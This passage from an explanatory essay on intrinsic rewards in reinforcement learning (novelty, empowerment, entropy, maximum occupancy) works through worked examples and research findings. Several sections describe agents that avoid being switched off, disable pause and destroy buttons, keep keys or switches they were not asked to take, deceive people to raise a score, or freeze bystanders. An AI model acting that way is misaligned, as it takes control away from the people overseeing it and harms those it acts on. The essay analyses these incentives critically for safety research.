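| Prediction error | Falls to zero | Stays at the level of the noise |
| Random network distillation | Falls close to zero | Can stay high |
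| Information gain | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

An agent rewarded for prediction error always has a reason to keep watching a noise source, but that does not always give it a reason to survive. The robot's charger is four steps from the screen and its battery holds ten units. At γ = 0.99, its best policy is to shuttle between the two forever. Counted from the moment it reaches the screen, shuttling is worth more than 90 bits, and watching until the battery dies is worth fewer than 30. At γ = 0.9, rewards that come after the long walks are discounted too heavily for shuttling to be the better choice. It is worth less than 17 bits, compared with about 20 for watching until the battery dies, so the best policy is to let the battery run out in front of the screen.

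A bonus based on visit counts never reaches zero, but it can also lead to shutdown. Suppose the robot's only reward is 1/√n for its nth visit to a square, and it leaves the off switch until last. Entering the switch earns 1, once. By the rule for alive bonuses, delaying this is worthwhile only while each step elsewhere earns more than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 that threshold is 0.1, so the robot should enter the switch after about a hundred visits to each of the other squares. If the run never ends, the total bonus grows without limit while the average per step falls to zero. Every policy then ties on both measures, as Viteri and colleagues show for their alarm machine.

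An agent can gain only a limited amount of information when its initial uncertainty is finite. A robot searching four equally likely boxes can gain at most 2 bits, however long it searches. After that, it has no reason either to go on or to stop, like the delivery robot once its parcel is on the shelf. A small penalty for acting would give it a reason to stop. If each coin toss carries a penalty of 0.01 bits, an agent seeking information about the coin's bias should stop after about 70 tosses, while an agent seeking surprise should never stop. Even without a penalty, a million tosses of a fair coin yield about 9 bits of information about its bias and a million bits of surprise.

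A bonus that has faded can also rise again. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus of Hou and colleagues decayed as the agent finished exploring the rooms it knew, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it reached a new region. The real world is so large that such an agent might not run out of things to learn in any useful span of time. Training methods can also offset the fading. Both 2018 studies divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied, which can scale a shrinking bonus back up.

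Some measures of progress reward slow learning. Viteri and colleagues compare a lesson that reveals four random bits at once with one that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the full lesson and 3 for the partial one. But if the bonus is the total change in the agent's probabilities, the agent earns 1.875 from the full lesson and 3 from the partial one, 1 for each bit. An agent trained on that bonus has reason to spread out its discoveries and to avoid making the last one.

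### Exploring enough to be certain

A bonus encourages exploration but doesn't guarantee any particular result. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what follows if an agent explores enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible. The agent must do this in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no restart after a mistake. Under their strong version of the guarantee, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best return available from its current position must shrink to zero with probability 1. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this requirement, because it already does as well as it can from there.

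The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: with rewards between 0 and 1, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

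The proof relies on rewards that the agent's evidence can't rule out. Suppose the agent has tried jumping off a ledge five times and never tries again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward for ever after a sixth jump. In that environment the agent permanently falls short of the best return, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, so the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at some plan carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%.

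The theorem applies even to an agent whose curiosity fades. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had earlier designed such an agent, called Inq, which has the strong guarantee. Its probability of exploring depends on expected information gain and goes to zero, which is compatible with the theorem. For example, an agent that tries a plan with probability 1/n at its nth opportunity explores less and less, but its expected number of attempts grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million opportunities.

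The word "incapacitated" suggests more than the theorem proves. An agent would satisfy the theorem's conclusion while working normally if its owners had permanently removed every means of destroying it. The paper replies that an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, would lose much else if it lost all access to self-destruction. That is plausible for an agent with broad powers but less so for a chess program, as the paper grants.

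The larger limit on the result is that an agent can be useful without the guarantee. The ideal agent AIXI lacks it and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always earns 0.5 and an uncertain one that earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that this step never comes. At γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action has earned 0 at step 100, trying it once more lowers the value to at most 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore stops trying the uncertain action, and may miss the higher reward forever.

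Existing remedies for dangerous exploration include penalising risk, learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation and taking only actions that the agent can probably undo. In a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen argues that exploration isn't safe, so "a person or some trusted entity" should do it for the agent. The 2020 paper applies this idea in an agent called Mentee, which maximises expected reward under its current beliefs but sometimes hands control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from it. If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite and it discounts the distant future, the probability of handing over goes to zero and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

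The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents with asymptotic guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. With this arrangement, exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and when Mentee acts on its own it can still walk into a trap that it has mistaken for a source of reward.

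## Rewards for having control over the future

A novelty bonus can fade once an agent knows its surroundings, but a reward for control need not, because it depends on what the agent could still bring about. A robot that knows every square of a room can still move around in it. The standard measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced in *Empowerment*. They wanted one quantity that could account for several things organisms seek. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move elsewhere, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, in which strategy improved when players learned to keep many moves available.

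### Measuring control in bits

Counting an agent's actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent as sending a message to itself. It chooses a sequence of n actions, A, and n steps later its sensors give a reading, S′. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the reading can carry about the actions:

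E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ (p(s′|a) / p(s′)).

The sum runs over all action sequences a and readings s′, and the maximum is over the probabilities p(a) that the agent could assign to the sequences. If each sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

In the centre of the nine-square room, the robot can end up in five different squares after one step by making one of its four moves or waiting, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as waiting, which leaves three results, or 1.58 bits. This maximum comes from making the three results equally likely. If the robot chose its five actions equally often, the reading would carry only 1.37 bits, because three of the five leave it where it is. Once the robot is off, every action has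 the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

Unreliable actions reduce the score. A switch with two settings gives 1 bit if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if one time in ten it does the opposite of what the agent chose. Pure noise adds nothing. The screen in the south-east corner brings 4 bits of surprise at every step but no empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect the pattern.

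Only effects that the agent perceives count toward its empowerment. A neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, it adds nothing to your empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes an agent that moves on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can both push and perceive the box, its five-step empowerment is higher near the box. If it can't push the box, perceiving the box doesn't change its empowerment.

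The control doesn't have to be useful for anything either. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash served no other purpose.

### A key and a locked door

Suppose the robot has no parcel to deliver and senses only its own position. A locked door in the middle of the north wall leads to a second room of nine squares. The key lies on the middle square along the east wall, and the robot picks it up by going there. The robot starts in the centre with plenty of battery. At each step it chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment, which is how researchers commonly turn the measure into behaviour.

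| Steps ahead | Waiting in the centre without the key | Moving to the east square and taking the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 3.17 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 3 | 3.17 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 4 | 3.32 bits | 3.70 bits |

With one or two steps of look-ahead, the robot leaves the key alone, because it couldn't get through the door in that time and the east square is a worse position than the centre. With three steps, it takes the key, because doing so brings one square of the second room within reach. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an empowerment-maximising agent five steps of look-ahead in their four-room grid so that it would consider entering other rooms.

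The robot then carries the key to the square beside the door. From there it can reach 16 squares in three steps, for a score of 4 bits. No neighbouring square scores higher, so it stops there without entering the second room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an agent with the key to its room has more control than one without it, even if it chooses to stay inside.

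The horizon also determines how well empowerment protects the robot. With a one-step horizon, the centre scores 2.32 bits whether the battery holds nine units or three, so the robot gets no early warning that it needs to recharge. A low battery reduces the score only when the horizon is longer.

### Holding an option without using it

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. Being able to jump adds a possible outcome, which raises the agent's empowerment. But if the fall would break the agent, it won't jump, because it would have less control afterwards. The probabilities p(a) in the formula are used only to score a state and are not the agent's policy. If the agent's movements are unreliable, it should also stay back from the edge, since it might fall by accident.

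Empowerment passes all three tests for an activity goal. No outcome completes it, a brick is as good as a parcel if the robot can move both, and being off scores zero. Yet the robot beside the door does nothing, while a restless robot would pace about after its delivery and an agent under the maximum occupancy principle would keep taking varied paths through both rooms. The robot by the door has still acquired a key that no task requires. Handing the key back for good would lower its score from 4 bits to 3.17, and switching itself off would lower it to zero. Someone watching it wait would see no sign that it prefers to keep the key and stay on until they asked for the key or reached for the switch.

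This preference can keep a robot away from people. Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety system that turned it off whenever it came within a set distance of a person. The robot's empowerment was zero inside that distance and low just outside it, because the person might step closer. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would therefore avoid the person. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that avoided standing where the player could shoot it. Its designers made it less inclined to flee by having it assume the player would never choose to kill it. So the avoidance depends on the agent's predictions about people as well as its goal.

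Such an agent's gains are limited. Doubling the number of results within reach adds only 1 bit, and an agent that chooses among five actions at each of three steps can never have more than 3 log₂ 5, or 6.97 bits. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can also raise its empowerment by improving its sensors and its actuators, the parts it acts with. A robot that could fit itself with another arm, or gain access to another computer, would have more actions to choose from and so a higher limit.

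### Does learning to act well maximise empowerment?

So far, empowerment has been the agent's stated goal. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideal learner ends up maximising empowerment whatever its reward. The best-known theorems on power-seeking treat power as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking also follows directly from empowerment, so even an AI scientist that wanted only to discover the truth might seek control for its own sake.

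The argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of the ideal agent AIXI. AIXI plans by examining every possible future, while Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions and improves on them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π*‖ζ) measures how far Self-AIXI's current mixture of policies, ζ, is from the optimal policy, π*. It is zero when the two agree.

The argument begins with a standard way to estimate empowerment. A model q looks at an outcome and guesses which actions led to it. The resulting estimate, variational empowerment, is

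estimate = I(A; S′) − D,

where D is the average divergence of the model's guesses from the correct probabilities. This identity is sound. A model that guesses badly underestimates the agent's control, and a perfect model gives the exact value.

Hayashi and Takahashi then equate the model's guesses with the agent's policy ζ and the correct probabilities with the optimal policy π*, which makes D the distance between the two policies. They don't derive this, and it is doubtful. The model infers which actions caused an outcome, whereas a policy selects the next action based on the past. In the paper's notation, the outcome is a history that already includes the actions, so the correct guess would be whatever the agent did, whether or not the optimal policy would have done the same.

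For the next step, Hayashi and Takahashi rely on a proof by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches the best possible return under suitable assumptions. From this they conclude that D(π*‖ζ) goes to zero. But different policies can earn equal returns. The delivery robot, for example, has several equally short routes to the shelf, and it gets the same return if it takes a different one from π*.

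Even if D reached zero, that would show only that the estimate had become exact. Suppose the robot is in a corner, where its true empowerment is 1.58 bits, and a poor model estimates 1.20. Better learning raises the estimate by 0.38 bits while the robot stays in the corner. Showing that the agent seeks power would require showing that it moves to states where I(A; S′) itself is higher, and the argument includes no such step.

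Hayashi and Takahashi describe the term that is supposed to supply the drive as an established part of Self-AIXI, but they also state that its weight, λ, is zero in the original agent. When λ is positive, as in their main text, their formula for choosing actions lowers the score of actions that π* favours more than ζ does, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. In their appendix, λ is negative.

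Finally, they compare two regions that give the same short-term reward, one where the agent has many possible actions and one where it has few. They argue that an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region with more control because it might discover valuable strategies there. But AIXI also plans for later rewards, so it would prefer that region as a means to reward, without any drive for control.

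The paper reports no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power and memory. It makes clear that an agent with empowerment among its goals would seek control even when this brings no reward, but that follows from the definition, as it did for the robot with the key. The stronger claim, that learning to maximise reward produces such a goal, remains unproved.

### Rewarding the human's control

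A robot that maximises its own empowerment may have reason to avoid people, so its designers could reward it for a person's empowerment instead. Salge and Polani proposed this as part of a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. When the person is near the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot blocks it so that they can pass. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore block the beam without any instruction about lasers, and would also keep out of the person's way.

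Salge and Polani add a reward for the influence that the person's actions have on what the robot senses, so that the robot doesn't drift away. This reward is higher near the distance at which the safety system turns the robot off, because the person can decide whether to stop it. The robot's own empowerment is lower there. They note that control over a shared object is limited, so one party can lose control when the other gains it. A robot rewarded for both its own control and the person's has to trade them off. In the dungeon game, a companion with a mixture of these rewards first escaped death, leaving the player to take minor damage, and then rescued the player.

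The proposal requires the robot to recognise people and to know what they can do and perceive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting ones. A robot with a short horizon might stop someone falling into a pit but ignore damage that takes years to appear. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would preserve itself in order to keep helping, in which case self-preservation would return as a means to human empowerment.

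A larger difficulty is that empowerment does not depend on what people want to control. Suppose a person cares only about whether their front door is open. A button that works the door gives them 1 bit of empowerment, while a panel of ten light switches gives them 10, even if nobody ever sees the lights change except on the panel itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with vast influence over irrelevant things to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have.

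### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that they would reach it if they tried. In their preferred version, the person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If a person can reach either of two goals with certainty, W is 1 bit. If they have a 50% chance at each of four goals, W is 0. The robot doesn't try to learn which goal the person actually has. The formula for total power across people gives extra weight to those with little, so no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking another person's last bit. The robot maximises this total "softly", meaning it usually chooses actions with high scores but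 sometimes chooses others, in case the measure omits something important.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. In the earlier example, the robot that maximised its own empowerment kept the key and stood beside the door. The result shows that the reward can produce useful help, but the experiment involved only one person, and it had no off switch, so it didn't test whether the robot would accept being stopped.

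They examined that question with a calculation. A robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. With its help, the person has a power of 100, measured as the sum of V(g)² before taking the logarithm. At each step there is a 1% chance that the person presses each enabled button, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. A robot that maximises fully then behaves as follows:

- If the person's power without the robot is about 1 or less, it disables both buttons.
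- If it is higher, the robot enables only the pause button.
- The robot never enables the destroy button at these settings. If the chance of the person pressing it falls to 0.1%, the robot enables both buttons once the person's power without it reaches about 92.

The robot refuses to be paused when the person depends on it for nearly everything, which is also when a faulty robot could do the most harm. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that the effects are undesirable. That reply relies on the robot's estimate of human power. People need a pause button most when this estimate is wrong, and Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

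Other reported side effects include acquiring resources as a by-product of helping. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches, only some of which have labels that a person can read. It gives the person the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. The robot ends up with more power than the person. It doesn't flip the switches it keeps, but it would if it had to do so to reach the next box.

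The robot may also mislead people. In another example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both do better by cooperating, and each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. With accurate beliefs, one would succeed for certain and the other only a third of the time. The robot's formula gives the more equal result a higher score, so the robot has reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and how they behave.

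### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham's robot takes everyone's power into account, but a personal assistant may serve only its user. Yang and colleagues studied how such an assistant affects a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant, and trained assistants with two different rewards. One rewarded the assistant for the user's empowerment three steps ahead, calculated with randomly chosen actions instead of the action probabilities that would maximise it. The other rewarded the assistant for helping the user reach the goal it inferred from the user's behaviour. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

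| What the assistant could do (100 layouts each) | Reward for user's empowerment | Reward for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The percentages are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. The two rewards gave similar results for the weaker assistants, but the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. In layouts with large losses, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal, and one that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants rewarded for the user's inferred goal treated the bystander as interference. The calculation of the user's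 empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, which gave the other assistants less reason to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The rates are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. The paper counts even the smallest loss as disempowerment, so a rate near 50% could include many trivial losses. In some cases the assistant merely left the bystander trapped in a corner, which counts because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The layouts were also atypical, because the program placed boxes around the user to make them need help. The 96% rate is much harder to dismiss, and it shows that an assistant with no goal concerning the bystander can learn to restrain them.

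Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The original reward had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders the assistant would also need to know what each can do.

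## Rewards for varied behaviour

The robot that maximised its empowerment took the key and then stood still beside the door, because empowerment measures what an agent could do. Rewards for varied behaviour depend on what it does. They measure variety by the entropy of the agent's policy. If the policy gives action a the probability π(a|s) in state s, its entropy there is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

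where the sum runs over the available actions. Work on this subject mostly uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. With four actions the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which the agent reaches by choosing all four equally often. If it takes one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, its entropy is 0.94.

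Unlike a novelty bonus, a reward for varied behaviour doesn't shrink as the agent gains experience. A robot that has crossed the same room a million times receives as much for moving at random as it did on its first day.

### Entropy in the return or only in the update

Designers add entropy to a task reward in two ways, which have different effects on what the agent seeks. One way is to count it as part of the return:

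G = Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ)),

where r is the task reward and the weight α sets how much variety counts. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a well-known training method with this objective. A later version, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), notes that the ordinary objective returns as α goes to zero. An agent trained this way has a reason to seek states from which it can go on acting in varied ways.

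The other way is to add entropy when the algorithm updates the policy at states the agent has already visited, and to estimate the return from the task reward only. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very common training method, uses entropy this way. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call entropy in the return an "entropy reward" and entropy in the update an "entropy cost", and warn that people often confuse the two.

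Suppose an agent with no task comes to a fork. One path leads to a corridor where only one action is possible at each step, and the other leads to a hall where four are possible. If entropy is included in the return, the hall is valuable and the corridor is worth nothing, so the agent almost always takes the hall. If entropy is included only in the update, both paths are worth zero and the agent takes each half the time, though it still moves at random if it enters the hall.

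### A hidden payment for survival

An agent in an absorbing state has no choices left, so it earns no more entropy. Take an agent with four actions, an entropy weight of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If it moves at random forever, the entropy in its return is worth

0.1 × ln 4 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 13.9.

The agent avoids a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, because continuing to collect the entropy bonus is worth more. The entropy term acts as an alive bonus of 0.139 per step, above the break-even bonus of 0.1 for these values. The agent would start finishing its task if the designers lowered the entropy term's weight below about 0.07.

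The size of the reward for varied behaviour also depends on how many actions the agent has. With two actions, acting randomly is worth only 6.9, and the agent goes to the goal. If it is given two more actions that duplicate the first two, it can't bring about anything new, but acting randomly is worth 13.9 again and the agent no longer goes to the goal. Its empowerment would stay the same, because empowerment counts only results that the agent can tell apart.

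Designers can stop rewarding random movement by measuring entropy relative to a uniform policy, which chooses all N available actions equally often. The reward is then H(s) − ln N, which is zero for random movement and negative for anything more predictable. Endless random movement is now worth 0, less than the 10 for reaching the goal.

The difference is large even when the agent is right beside the goal. Suppose that one of its four actions finishes the task and the other three leave it where it is. Solving for the policy that each version settles on gives these probabilities:

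| How entropy counts | Chance of finishing on each step |
|---|---|
| In the return | 0.005% |
| In the return, relative to a uniform policy | 72% |
| Only in the update | 62% |

The second and third agents take slightly longer than they need to because they still get some reward for variety, but they usually finish within a step or two. The first agent takes about 19,000 steps on average.

Relative entropy has its own side effects. A robot that waits on its charger forever loses 0.139 per step, for a total of −13.9, while moving at random and being switched off are both worth 0. Like an idleness penalty, this discourages the robot from resting but gives it no reason to avoid being switched off. Relative entropy also penalises purposeful movement, so if the goal is 55 or more steps away, walking straight to it scores lower than wandering aimlessly and never arriving.

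The correction also depends on which actions count as available after the end. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that the incentive to survive comes back if the uniform policy has the same actions in every state, including absorbing ones. In the example, being off would then score −0.139 per step forever, adding up to 13.9 less than random movement.

### The payment in trained agents

Yu and colleagues call this effect "reward inflation" and tested it on a chain of five positions. The agent started at the left end, lost 0.05 per step, and could end the episode only by reaching the right end. Its action was a number between −1 and 1, and it moved right only if that number was at least 0.8. Choosing uniformly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of ln 2, so with an entropy weight of 0.2 the agent earned about 0.14 per step for acting at random, which turned the loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.09.

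Each version had nine training runs. Soft actor-critic with a fixed weight made hardly any progress, because the agent never had an incentive to reach the end. Two modified versions did well. One used entropy only in the update, and the other subtracted a running average from the entropy reward so that its mean stayed near zero. When soft actor-critic could lower the weight automatically during training, it eventually succeeded in every run but took longer to learn. The researchers then changed the chain so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, and all three methods did equally well with the adjustable weight. This supports their explanation, since only the ending had changed.

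For continuous actions, such as turning a joint, entropy can be negative. The entropy of a uniform choice over a range of width w is ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. A joint that can turn through 0.5 radians therefore has a maximum entropy of −0.69. The entropy term then penalises each step, and the agent may end the episode too soon. Measured in degrees, the same range is 28.6 wide and the maximum entropy is 3.35, so changing the units can give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode instead.

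A more natural test used a simulated two-legged robot that could earn a reward of 300 by covering a long course and lost 100 if it fell, which also ended the episode. Soft actor-critic sometimes produced a robot that did the splits and stayed on the spot. After about a million training steps, most of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,600 steps. The entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million steps, yet the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. The fall penalty can't be the whole reason, because the modified versions faced the same penalty and soon stopped doing the splits. Slow learning explains why the behaviour outlasted the entropy reward that had encouraged it, without supposing that the robot had acquired a drive.

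The effect is far from universal. On four standard locomotion tasks, including three in which a fall could end the episode, the methods performed almost equally. On some robot-arm tasks that could not end early, including entropy in the return still hurt performance. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing size of the entropy reward made values harder to learn, or that the reward distracted the agent from the task. Across their experiments, using entropy only in the update worked as well as or better than using it in both the update and the return. Most of the practical benefit of entropy therefore seems not to require an agent that seeks future variety.

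An entropy reward doesn't always protect the agent either. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a robot that can act in more varied ways by overextending its joints. If the gain in entropy outweighs the penalty for damage, the robot has reason to destroy itself. An agent avoids this only if it foresees the variety it will lose and doesn't discount that loss too heavily.

### The maximum occupancy principle

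The maximum occupancy principle removes the task altogether. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the return of a path as

R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β],

where p is the probability that the action leads to the next state. An agent gets a high return from a path made of improbable steps. Averaged over paths, this equals the discounted sum of α times the entropy of its actions and β times the entropy of their results. In most of the experiments α was 1 and β was 0, so only the variety of the agent's own actions counted. That is the objective of soft actor-critic with the task reward set to zero.

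The logarithm follows from a few conditions. The gain from a step should depend smoothly on the step's probability and be larger for less probable steps. The gain expected from a path should equal the sum of the gains expected from its parts. For example, a step with probability 1/4 followed by one with probability 1/2 makes a path with probability 1/8, and ln 8 = ln 4 + ln 2. The researchers prove that only the logarithm satisfies these conditions, up to a constant factor. The proof establishes how to measure path occupancy, but it is not evidence that animals or trained agents pursue it.

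A reward for varied behaviour is the purest of the activity goals, because an agent can't earn it by sitting still. An agent that repeats one action forever scores zero, the same as a dead one, so it has to stay alive and keep varying its actions.

### Why death is worth nothing and food is worth something

When actions have predictable results and β = 0, the best achievable value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(γV(s′)),

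where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state each one leads to. The best policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)). In an absorbing state, the only action leads back to the same state, so the equation becomes V = γV. Since γ is below 1, V must be 0. An agent that always has nine actions and never dies has a value of ln 9 / (1 − γ), or about 220 with γ = 0.99.

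The agent strongly avoids death, but not absolutely. Suppose it has four actions at every step and one of them is fatal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy takes the fatal action about once in 59,000 steps. With γ = 0.5, it does so about once in 11, because future rewards are discounted more heavily. The policy gives every available action a nonzero probability, since a tiny chance of taking an action adds more to the entropy reward than it takes from expected future reward.

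Food matters in this formula only because an agent without energy can't move, so states with more energy lead to more varied futures. In the four-room experiment, each room was a five-by-five grid with food in the corner furthest from the doors. An agent had up to nine actions, counting diagonal moves and doing nothing, but it couldn't choose to walk into a wall, so it had only four in a corner. The food squares were among the worst places for immediate variety, yet the agent still went straight to them when its energy ran low.

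The main comparison used a food gain of 10 units, an energy store of 100 and episodes of 50,000 steps. Over a wide range of food gains, the maximum-occupancy agent visited every square, while a randomly moving agent starved before it had visited much of the arena.

The paper introduces the reward seeker, which lingered near one food source, as maximising food, but its supplement shows that the agent was rewarded mainly for staying alive. It received 1 per step for being alive and a reward 100,000 times smaller for reaching food, to break ties. The experiment is therefore a good comparison of two activity goals, because both agents had reason to eat and survive but only the maximum-occupancy agent had reason to travel. The researchers also made the reward seeker act at random on 45% of its steps, the most it could while surviving as long as the other agent. Its randomness was the same everywhere,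 whereas the maximum-occupancy agent could be predictable near starvation and varied when it was safe.

All the agents in the four rooms calculated their policies from a complete model of the arena, so the experiment didn't test learning. The researchers tested learning with a simulated four-legged robot, which they trained using soft actor-critic and no task reward. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. It learned to stay upright, walk, jump and spin. When they gave it a limited supply of energy and put food some distance away, it went directly to the food and then wandered off in varied directions.

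The agents also behaved differently when survival took skill. In a version of the cart and pole where the pole could lean up to 36 degrees, an agent with an alive bonus kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side. In another grid, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach food. An agent rewarded for survival circled an obstacle clockwise about 90% of the time. The maximum-occupancy agent went round in both directions almost equally often, sometimes after teasing the cat.

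### Noise, pets and control

When β is above zero, unpredictable results count as variety too. If α = β = 1 and the futures are otherwise the same, an action that leads to either of two equally likely states gets twice the probability of an action with one certain result. This exposes the agent to a version of the noisy television problem.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in the room because of its immediate variety. Agents with a higher discount factor, which looked further ahead, spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food from inside it and so risked being unable to move later.

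In another experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. The paper calls this a basic form of altruism, but the pet's position affects the agent's return only as a source of unpredictable states. The agent would have the same reason to release anything else that moved at random, whether or not that helped the pet.

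Setting β below zero rewards varied actions with predictable results, which approximates empowerment. In the four rooms, the agent that maximised five-step empowerment preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach many squares, and went to the food when its energy was low. It alternated between the two for the rest of the episode. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent kept the pole nearly upright, where small pushes give the most control.

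### Agents that don't know where the food is

In the original experiments, the agent could see everything relevant. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, from September 2026, extends the principle to an agent that must track probabilities. The agent's world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent can tell whether a source is full or empty only by standing on it. While away from a source, it updates its belief using what it knows about how often food disappears and returns. The value of a situation now depends on the agent's position, its energy and these beliefs.

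The agent could store 30 units of energy and gained 15 from a full food source. When it had more than about 15 units, it explored widely and often switched between the sources. When it had less, its choices became less varied and it headed for food. It received no reward for food or for information about food.

The paper compares the maximum-occupancy agent with agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks states that it expects or prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The active-inference agents' only preference was to avoid zero energy, and the paper varies how strictly they followed the best available plan. At the setting where their lifespan was closest to the maximum-occupancy agent's, the active-inference agent made 3.8 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, while the maximum-occupancy agent made 13.3. The active-inference agent also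 spent more of its time standing on food (41% versus 26%).

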